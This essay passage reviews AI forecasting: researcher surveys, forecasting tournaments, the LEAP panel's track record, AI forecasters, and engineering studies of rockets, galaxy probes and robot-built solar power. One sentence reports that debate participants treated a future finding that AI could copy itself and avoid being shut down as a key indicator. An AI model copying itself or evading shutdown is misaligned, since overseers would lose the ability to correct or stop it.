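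In the city-building simulation, every model overestimated rare events, an error that matters particularly for long-range questions about AI. The events had a true probability of 1.5% on average, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less, but an AI that gives human extinction a 5% chance might still be making the same error.

The models also underestimated how far quantities could grow in Freeciv. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with about 25% if the forecasts had been well calibrated. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of measles cases in the United States between 1928 and 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. This is some evidence that forecasting errors in a game can reveal similar errors in forecasts about the real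 world.

The tests may understate what AI can do. Lee and colleagues mostly used each model's lowest reasoning setting, and they gave the models only a written report, while the true probabilities reflected everything in the saved game. But the real world is more complicated than Freeciv, and its rules can change. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested how well models forecast the effects of changed conditions in simulated systems. Every model did well when the future repeated familiar conditions and much worse when the conditions were new.

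## What surveys and tournaments about AI have shown

Over the past decade, researchers have collected AI forecasts from thousands of people. They can now check many of the shorter-range forecasts against what happened, but nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival until AGI arrives.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would reach a high general level of intelligence. The median respondent put the chance of this at 50% by some time between 2040 and 2050, and at 90% by 2075. The research group AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last one in September 2026.

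*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues the year before. Of these, 1,714 were asked when human-level AI would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

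The 50% date moved from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that year. Respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2022. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about the distant future than about what AI would soon be able to do.

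The form of the question changed the forecasts about as much as a year of news did. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the chance by each. The first group put the chance at 50% after 17 years, and the second after 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

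### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The corresponding date for every *task* was 2047, and the two dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. They should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

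Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have taken "occupations", but not "tasks", to include physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only what was feasible.

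*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers. The table gives the median answer to each version of the question. The respondents in the first column are different from those in the other two.

| Machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance over the longest period asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
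| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

A typical AI researcher in 2023 either gave full automation an even chance of happening by 2043 or thought it unlikely before 2073, depending on which version of the survey they received.

The combined dates also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Adamczewski found that many put the chance of automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 close to 0%, while many others put it close to 100%. Averaging such answers can produce a figure of about 50% that hardly anybody believes. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048.

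That is a better summary than "2047", the date most often quoted, because it shows the disagreement. But it requires treating the two questions as noisy measures of the same belief, and nobody has shown that they are. Sarma and colleagues report that other methods, prediction markets and models based on computing power, give dates centred on the 2030s.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

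In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether debate, which surveys don't include, would bring people's views closer together. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to encourage both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

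The superforecasters and AI experts hardly changed each other's minds. At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

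| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Both expected too much from green technology, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

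Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no more accurate than extending the trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so the result doesn't show that judgment is useless when a trend breaks.

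The organisers had hoped that the short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the people who did best on the 38 questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did worst.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Perhaps the tournament covered too many subjects for anyone to change their mind about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a test of *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One group, made up of nine superforecasters and two experts, was sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The other group was 11 experts who were worried about AI, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and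 people in the effective altruism movement.

The participants had eight weeks to read, write and talk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

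The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* goes through four possible explanations. The first is that people had not listened or had not understood each other. This seems unlikely, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement is that the participants expected different things to happen in the next few years. They looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the most useful they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were not important to either side.

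Both the worried group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

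The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought they needed such arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

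Both readers have a point, and a sample of 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't show which of them is right. The project shows that more discussion alone is unlikely to produce agreement. It also explains why near-term evidence has had so little effect on this debate, since neither side based its view mainly on what AI would do by 2030.

### How the LEAP panel did

Since June 2025 the institute has asked LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, new questions about once a month. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, and Todd's own, with what had happened by October 2026. The table adds two results from the institute's reports.

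| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's time horizon for 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
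| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was too low, and most of the panel's forecasts were even lower. Even *AI 2027*, whose scenario is unusually fast, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

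The programming result is less impressive than it looks because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it almost immediately. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the problems change over time. The forecast was too low in either case, but only by a few problems.

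The forecasts of METR's time horizon are more revealing, because the panel made them in April and May 2026, when the trend was well known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey gave panellists 1.5 hours as the current record. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, close to the slower, long-run rate, that would take 17 months, until September 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implied a marked slowdown.

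Forecasters did better on the economy. Most correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Forecasters have therefore underestimated what AI can do and how much companies earn from it, but they were right that the rest of the economy would change slowly.

Todd concludes that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, one could expect it in six to 18 months. This rule is lenient, because it allows a prediction up to three times as long to come true as the forecaster did. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. It did not, but under Todd's rule Musk would have until the end of 2027.

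Todd is not neutral either, having argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But Todd reports that several figures in that article were too low, and that a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Forecasts of a solution to a famous problem

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers thought AI would need 27 years, or until 2050, to have an even chance of solving a long-standing unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. They gave 22 years for proving theorems that a top journal would publish. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for solving a long-standing problem was about 2054, according to Todd, about four years later than in the previous survey even though AI had been improving rapidly.

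The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 30% or less. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a solution that year.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

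The researchers' answers in 2023 were inconsistent with each other. Their date for machines being able to do every task better than people was 2047, but their date for solving hard mathematical problems, which is one of those tasks, was 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and few are likely to have compared them. This suggests that many answers were rough impressions, which is another reason not to put much weight on the exact year.

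Todd says the 7% came partly from assuming a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, but the proofs have refuted it for mathematics.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI has also become good at forecasting. Teams of the best AI forecasters have competed against teams of professionals on the platform Metaculus since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, which is effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

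The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a group that stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair and the institute had raised it too.

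Another complaint concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters' median and the best AI system came close. Matching a superforecaster on these questions may therefore require little more than copying the price without making it less accurate.

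Earlier claims that AI had caught up were even weaker, because they mostly relied on tests with questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that the answers can leak into such tests. The Metaculus results don't have this problem and are the best evidence of a tie.

Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after working with an AI forecasting company. AI forecasters still make mistakes with probabilities and miss connections that people would notice. Their great advantage is speed, since they can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, and they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies.

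Little is known about how AI forecasters handle longer horizons. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one system how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but all of them could reflect the same mistake.

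They may have, because the first system's explanation was that halving the number of colds would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose there is a 35% chance of such acceleration in time to matter, and that it would raise the chance of success to 30%. The answer should then be

0.65 × 7% + 0.35 × 30% = 15%

which is about twice as high. Long-range forecasts about medicine, energy or war now depend on a forecast about AI, and that is where forecasters have recently done worst.

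### Why the forecasts were too low

Alexander reports that some experts think the forecasting errors need no special explanation, because even good forecasters are sometimes wrong. Forecasts about AI also tend to be wrong together, because a single cause, such as faster progress than expected, can make them all too low.

How strongly the 2022 tournament's four AI results favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' depends on whether the results were independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results would then be 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. But if all four depended on the same underlying pace of progress, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters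 and 8.6% for the experts. That is a ratio of less than four, so the four results together would be little more evidence than one.

This is a good defence of a single set of forecasts, but it weakens each time forecasters repeat the mistake. People who were surprised in 2023 could have adjusted before 2025, and LEAP's panellists could have adjusted before spring 2026. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

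A more likely cause is the habit of expecting slow change, which makes forecasters more accurate in most subjects. AI systems that base their forecasts on historical frequencies would be similarly cautious. These systems also underestimated growth in Lee and colleagues' simulated games, where opinions about AI could not have influenced them.

Todd also identifies two specific mistakes. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, a similar amount of progress should later take it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Misjudging this makes a test with low scores seem years from being solved. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both errors, and the later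 forecasts were more accurate.

Some forecasters were not too cautious about AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast how AI would progress by the end of that year. Half of them expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The group was also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against a result of 81%).

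But they expected the leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year, and the companies earned $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. So at least the people who expected the fast trend to continue could forecast test scores well a year ahead, but they were not much better than anyone else at forecasting its effects on business and public opinion.

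### What follows for 2050

In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as AI that could outperform a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the professional's cost. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

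These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%, at about 2057.

The forecasters' large error about mathematics may be a reason to move the experts' date for AGI earlier, but it isn't clear by how much. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026, a little over four years earlier, after 13 months instead of 64. If AGI also comes four years early, the experts' 2050 becomes 2046. If it instead takes a fifth of the expected time, 2050 becomes 2031. The second correction assumes that progress will speed up as much in law, management and sales, where success is harder to check, as it did in mathematics. The forecasters' accuracy about output and employment is a reason to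 doubt that, although effects on these may come later.

People's beliefs about short-term AI progress are also a poor guide to their beliefs about AGI. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about how much one can infer from test scores. Even perfect forecasts of next year's scores would not help settle which of them is right.

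A mistaken short-range prediction counts against a long-range forecast that relied on it. Anyone who expected AGI around 2050 because they thought machines would need until then to do original mathematics has lost that reason. Someone who chose the same date because robots are clumsy, or because companies are slow to reorganise, has much less reason to change it. It would help if surveys recorded people's reasons as well as their dates, as LEAP does. If experts had given their reasons in the months before the proofs, they could have said afterwards which ones had failed.

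LEAP's panellists have changed their minds only slightly so far. In 2025 and in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology like electricity and 9 for one like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They gave these answers before the proofs of autumn 2026.

Foreign policy experts agree even less about what AI will bring. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that they disagreed about almost every aspect of 2035 but agreed that governments are failing to keep up with AI.

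More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. Such an affirmation would be much stronger evidence about AGI than any test score. If he hasn't made one by 2030, both groups will have been nearly right, and the result will give little help in choosing between forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2035 and forecasts that it will arrive in 2100.

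## Engineering and economic studies that assume a given level of AI

Surveys and tournaments mostly ask when AI will reach some level of ability. Researchers can instead assume AI has reached that level and work out what it could build or how fast the economy would grow. JS Denain and Anson Ho called for more of this work in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an Epoch AI newsletter post of July 2026. The post gives their own views, which Epoch AI doesn't necessarily share.

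Denain and Ho were responding to claims like Cotra's about near-light-speed spacecraft. Other people have made similar claims about *Dyson swarms*, clouds of solar collectors around a star. Denain and Ho split the claim into two parts. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that automated research would quickly produce AIs far better than human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs could develop the technologies within a couple of years. That depends on how hard the technologies are to develop, which almost nobody has tried to find out.

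They propose three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State some assumptions about AI. For example, each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The assumptions could also cover how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

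Suppose human researchers would need 30 years to develop some machine, with 24 years of thinking and design and six years of waiting for experiments. AIs that think ten times faster but can't speed up the experiments would need 24/10 + 6 = 8.4 years. AIs that think a hundred times faster would need 6.2 years. Still faster AIs would save almost no more time, so a better estimate would have to come from studying the experiments.

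One of the three objections Denain and Ho answer is that people have already done this work. They reply that economists usually estimate AI's effect on total output, which may reveal little about any one technology. Other researchers point to living things that multiply quickly, such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, but nobody knows whether the comparison holds for machines built by AI. Exploratory engineers come closest, but they rarely state what they assume about AI. Denain and Ho could think of only one public study that states its assumptions, a design for solar power by Damon Binder.

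They answer the objection that the future is too uncertain with two cases in which exploratory engineering worked, rockets and communications satellites. They admit that they chose successes and that the full record might be worse. They answer the last objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, with the lower-bound argument about a billion expert-level AIs.

The second half of the claim needs separate support. Genewein and colleagues think AI may advance far beyond human level, but they warn that this wouldn't make it omnipotent or guarantee that it could build Dyson spheres.

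### Tsiolkovsky's rockets

In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket got to space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His argument is the classic example of exploratory engineering.

A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards, and at first it has to push along all the fuel it hasn't burned yet. Each time it burns 1% of its current mass, it gains about 1% of the exhaust speed. These gains compound, so

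m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/v)

where m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass left when the fuel is gone, Δv is the total gain in speed and v is the speed of the exhaust. Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance.

| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Launch mass for each ton that reaches orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 tons |
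| Modern solid fuel | 2.7 | About 33 tons |
| Gunpowder | 1.0 | About 12,000 tons |

Hydrogen's exhaust is only 4.4 times faster than gunpowder's, but it cuts the launch mass by a factor of about 1,400 because the exhaust speed is in the exponent.

The ton that reaches orbit includes the engines and empty tanks. If they make up a tenth of the fuelled rocket's mass, excluding cargo, the hydrogen rocket can deliver about 2% of its launch mass as cargo. That is enough to be useful, and engineers can increase it by dropping empty tanks in stages on the way up. But a gunpowder rocket with casings of the same relative weight would need more than 30,000 tons at launch for each ton of cargo, even with an unlimited number of stages.

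This calculation showed that known fuels contained enough energy to reach space. Anyone in 1903 who still thought spaceflight impossible had to find a mistake in the equation or explain why nobody could build a light enough tank. The calculation also ruled out gunpowder, but not solid fuels in general. Chemists later made much better ones, and rockets that burn only solid fuel have put satellites into orbit. Showing that something is impossible is harder than showing that it is possible, because it means ruling out every alternative instead of finding one design that works on paper.

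The equation could not predict when large rockets would be built. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler notes that physicists in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion well, but nobody had the metalworking techniques and engineering experience to build large aerospace vehicles. When these would be developed depended on industry and on who would pay. The German army paid for the first rocket to reach space, which was built as a weapon.

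Arthur C. Clarke proposed geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite about 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth takes one day to go round, so if it orbits above the equator, it stays over the same spot. Three of them, equally spaced, can relay radio, television and telephone signals to almost everywhere except the regions around the poles. Clarke needed only the law of gravity and some geometry to show this, but he couldn't have used them to work out when somebody would build a rocket powerful enough to put the satellites there.

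### Probes to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg used the same method on a much larger scale to estimate how much energy people would need to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that machines can do any task a person can do, in addition to their assumption about copying nature, and most of the rest of their study is arithmetic.

In one version, a launcher near the sun fires probes carrying the 30-gram replicator at 80% of the speed of light, and each probe has a fusion rocket to slow itself down at the other end. The exhaust of that rocket moves at about 8.4% of the speed of light, c. At such speeds, the rocket equation becomes

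m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(Δv/c) ÷ (v/c)) = exp(1.10/0.0843) ≈ 460,000

The whole probe therefore weighs about 14 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. At 80% of light speed, probes could reach about 762 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume two probes per galaxy, in case dust destroys one. Each of the 1.52 billion probes would have 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules.

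The sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. "Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a Dyson swarm turns a third of this into useful power and that the launcher passes half of that on to the probes. The launches would then take about 21,600 seconds, or the six hours in the title.

Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a version with fission rockets, their least conservative assumption, which requires the rocket to extract 90% of the energy theoretically available from uranium. Current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the probe would weigh about 3,500 tons instead of 31, because efficiency appears in the exponent of the formula for the probe's mass. But the launches would still take only about two days instead of half an hour, so a hundredfold error hardly affects the conclusion.

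The mass of the replicator matters far more. With a 500-ton replicator, the fusion version needs 11,400 years of the sun's output instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg call this insignificant on a cosmic scale, which is reasonable when asking why no aliens have arrived, but the difference is decisive when asking what AI might do this century.

Their estimate of 31 years for turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm also depends mostly on one assumption, that processing each batch of material and putting it in place takes five years, a figure they chose to be cautious. This step accounts for nearly all of the 31 years because, on their other figures, a collector in orbit near Mercury would generate enough energy to mine and launch the material for its own replacement in less than three days. If machines could process and place each batch in a month, the same model would finish in roughly two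 years.

An explicit assumption about AI would help most in judging whether robots could turn Martian or Mercurian rock into working collectors in a month. That depends on the factories, which the paper does not model. It counts the energy for mining and launching, but not what it would take to build the mining machines, launchers and workshops.

Work since then has mostly left out the engineering. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping, who found earlier studies too complicated. His model uses only the speed of the probes, the rate at which galaxies become "infected" with them, and the time when the first probes appear. It can be used to study how probes would spread through the universe, but someone still has to show that they could reach a given speed.

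### Solar power built by robots

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), did include the factories. In the fourth post of the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its energy supply.

The central quantity is the *energy payback time*, the time a power system takes to generate as much energy as went into building it. If this is T, a system that puts all its output into building copies of itself can grow at a rate of at most 1/T. Today's large solar farms take about a year to pay back their energy, mostly because manufacturers make the panels sturdy enough to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to produce its replacement.

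Binder therefore designed a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and staple down. Two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, generate the electricity. Batteries made largely of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. With industrial processes that use as much energy as today's, building the system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt of average power it delivers. One watt is one joule per second, so after 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, the system has delivered as much energy as was used to build it.

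The factories need energy too. A pot for smelting aluminium, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces metal containing about 62 terajoules' worth of energy each year. It has to run for about 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that went into it. Normally this cost is negligible because the pot lasts for years. But in a fast-growing economy most machines are new, and each has made few products over which to spread its cost. The faster the growth, the more the factories add to the payback time. Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes. With λ as the growth rate per day, the payback time comes to about 10.4 + 154λ days. The highest possible growth rate then satisfies

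λ(10.4 + 154λ) = 1

which gives λ = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise this to 16 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, the doubling time before those delays would be 32 days.

Parts of the design don't exist at commercial scale, notably the double-layer perovskite cells. The design also needs a catalyst in the batteries to last a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Simpler catalysts could replace it and would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%. Once the panels supply about 100 terawatts, some five times current world power use, they would need more caesium and iodine than the world's known reserves contain. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's level to 100 terawatts in about six weeks, so Binder's AIs would need a caesium-free panel and iodine from seawater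 almost at once.

Binder used Anthropic's Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of each plant. As a check, Binder compared the ten most important plants with the corresponding American industries. Most were no more than six times lighter relative to their output, but the transport fleet was 19 times lighter because it would run around the clock.

The study is weakest outside the energy sector. Binder's formula sets an upper limit on growth, so it shows only that energy wouldn't stop the economy from doubling in weeks. The economy would also have to double its robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, and Binder says these are harder to analyse from first principles. The study assumes abundant robot labour without calculating how fast robots can build more robots.

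It also assumes decades of engineering progress without estimating how long AIs would need to make it. Denain and Ho include that estimate as their third step whenever the technology doesn't exist yet. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that Binder's analyses show that an "industrial explosion" is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. This seems right, although Binder mainly set out to show that it is possible.

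### Designs that nobody has built

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed machines that would build products molecule by molecule. Thirty-four years later, no such factory exists, which raises the question of whether exploratory engineering failed in this case.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government, reported in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) that practical molecular manufacturing would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy. Supporters had given technical arguments that all three were attainable. The council's committee did not refute these arguments, but it saw a large gap between them and the idea of making computers or buildings this way at low cost. The report's closing paragraph, reprinted in the blog post *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), concludes that the speeds and error rates engineers would eventually reach "cannot be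 reliably predicted at this time", and recommends funding researchers who can produce experimental demonstrations.

If each step in assembling a product goes wrong with probability p, and nothing corrects the errors, then a product with N steps comes out perfect with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a million steps, this is 37% if the error rate is one in a million, and about 0.005% if it is one in 100,000. A manufacturer can check and correct parts along the way, as living cells do, but the design then has to include the machinery for checking.

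In 2026 the company CBN Nano Technologies reported experiments on part of this problem. One old objection was that atoms would stick to any tool that picked them up. According to Future Timeline (2026), the company's researchers avoided this by using a molecule with a fragment of two carbon atoms built into it as the tool. When the tool touches a prepared spot on a silicon surface, the fragment bonds to the silicon, and when the tool pulls away, its link to the fragment breaks.

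*Mechanosynthesis* reports that the researchers also removed chosen hydrogen and silicon atoms and joined carbon atoms together, but had not built a molecular assembler. Robert Freitas, who designed the 500-ton probe in 1980, is a co-author of the main papers. A profile of one of the company's scientists in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* presents the work as the step from theory to experiment. That description is fair for placing a few atoms, but speed, error rates and energy use at an industrial scale are still open questions.

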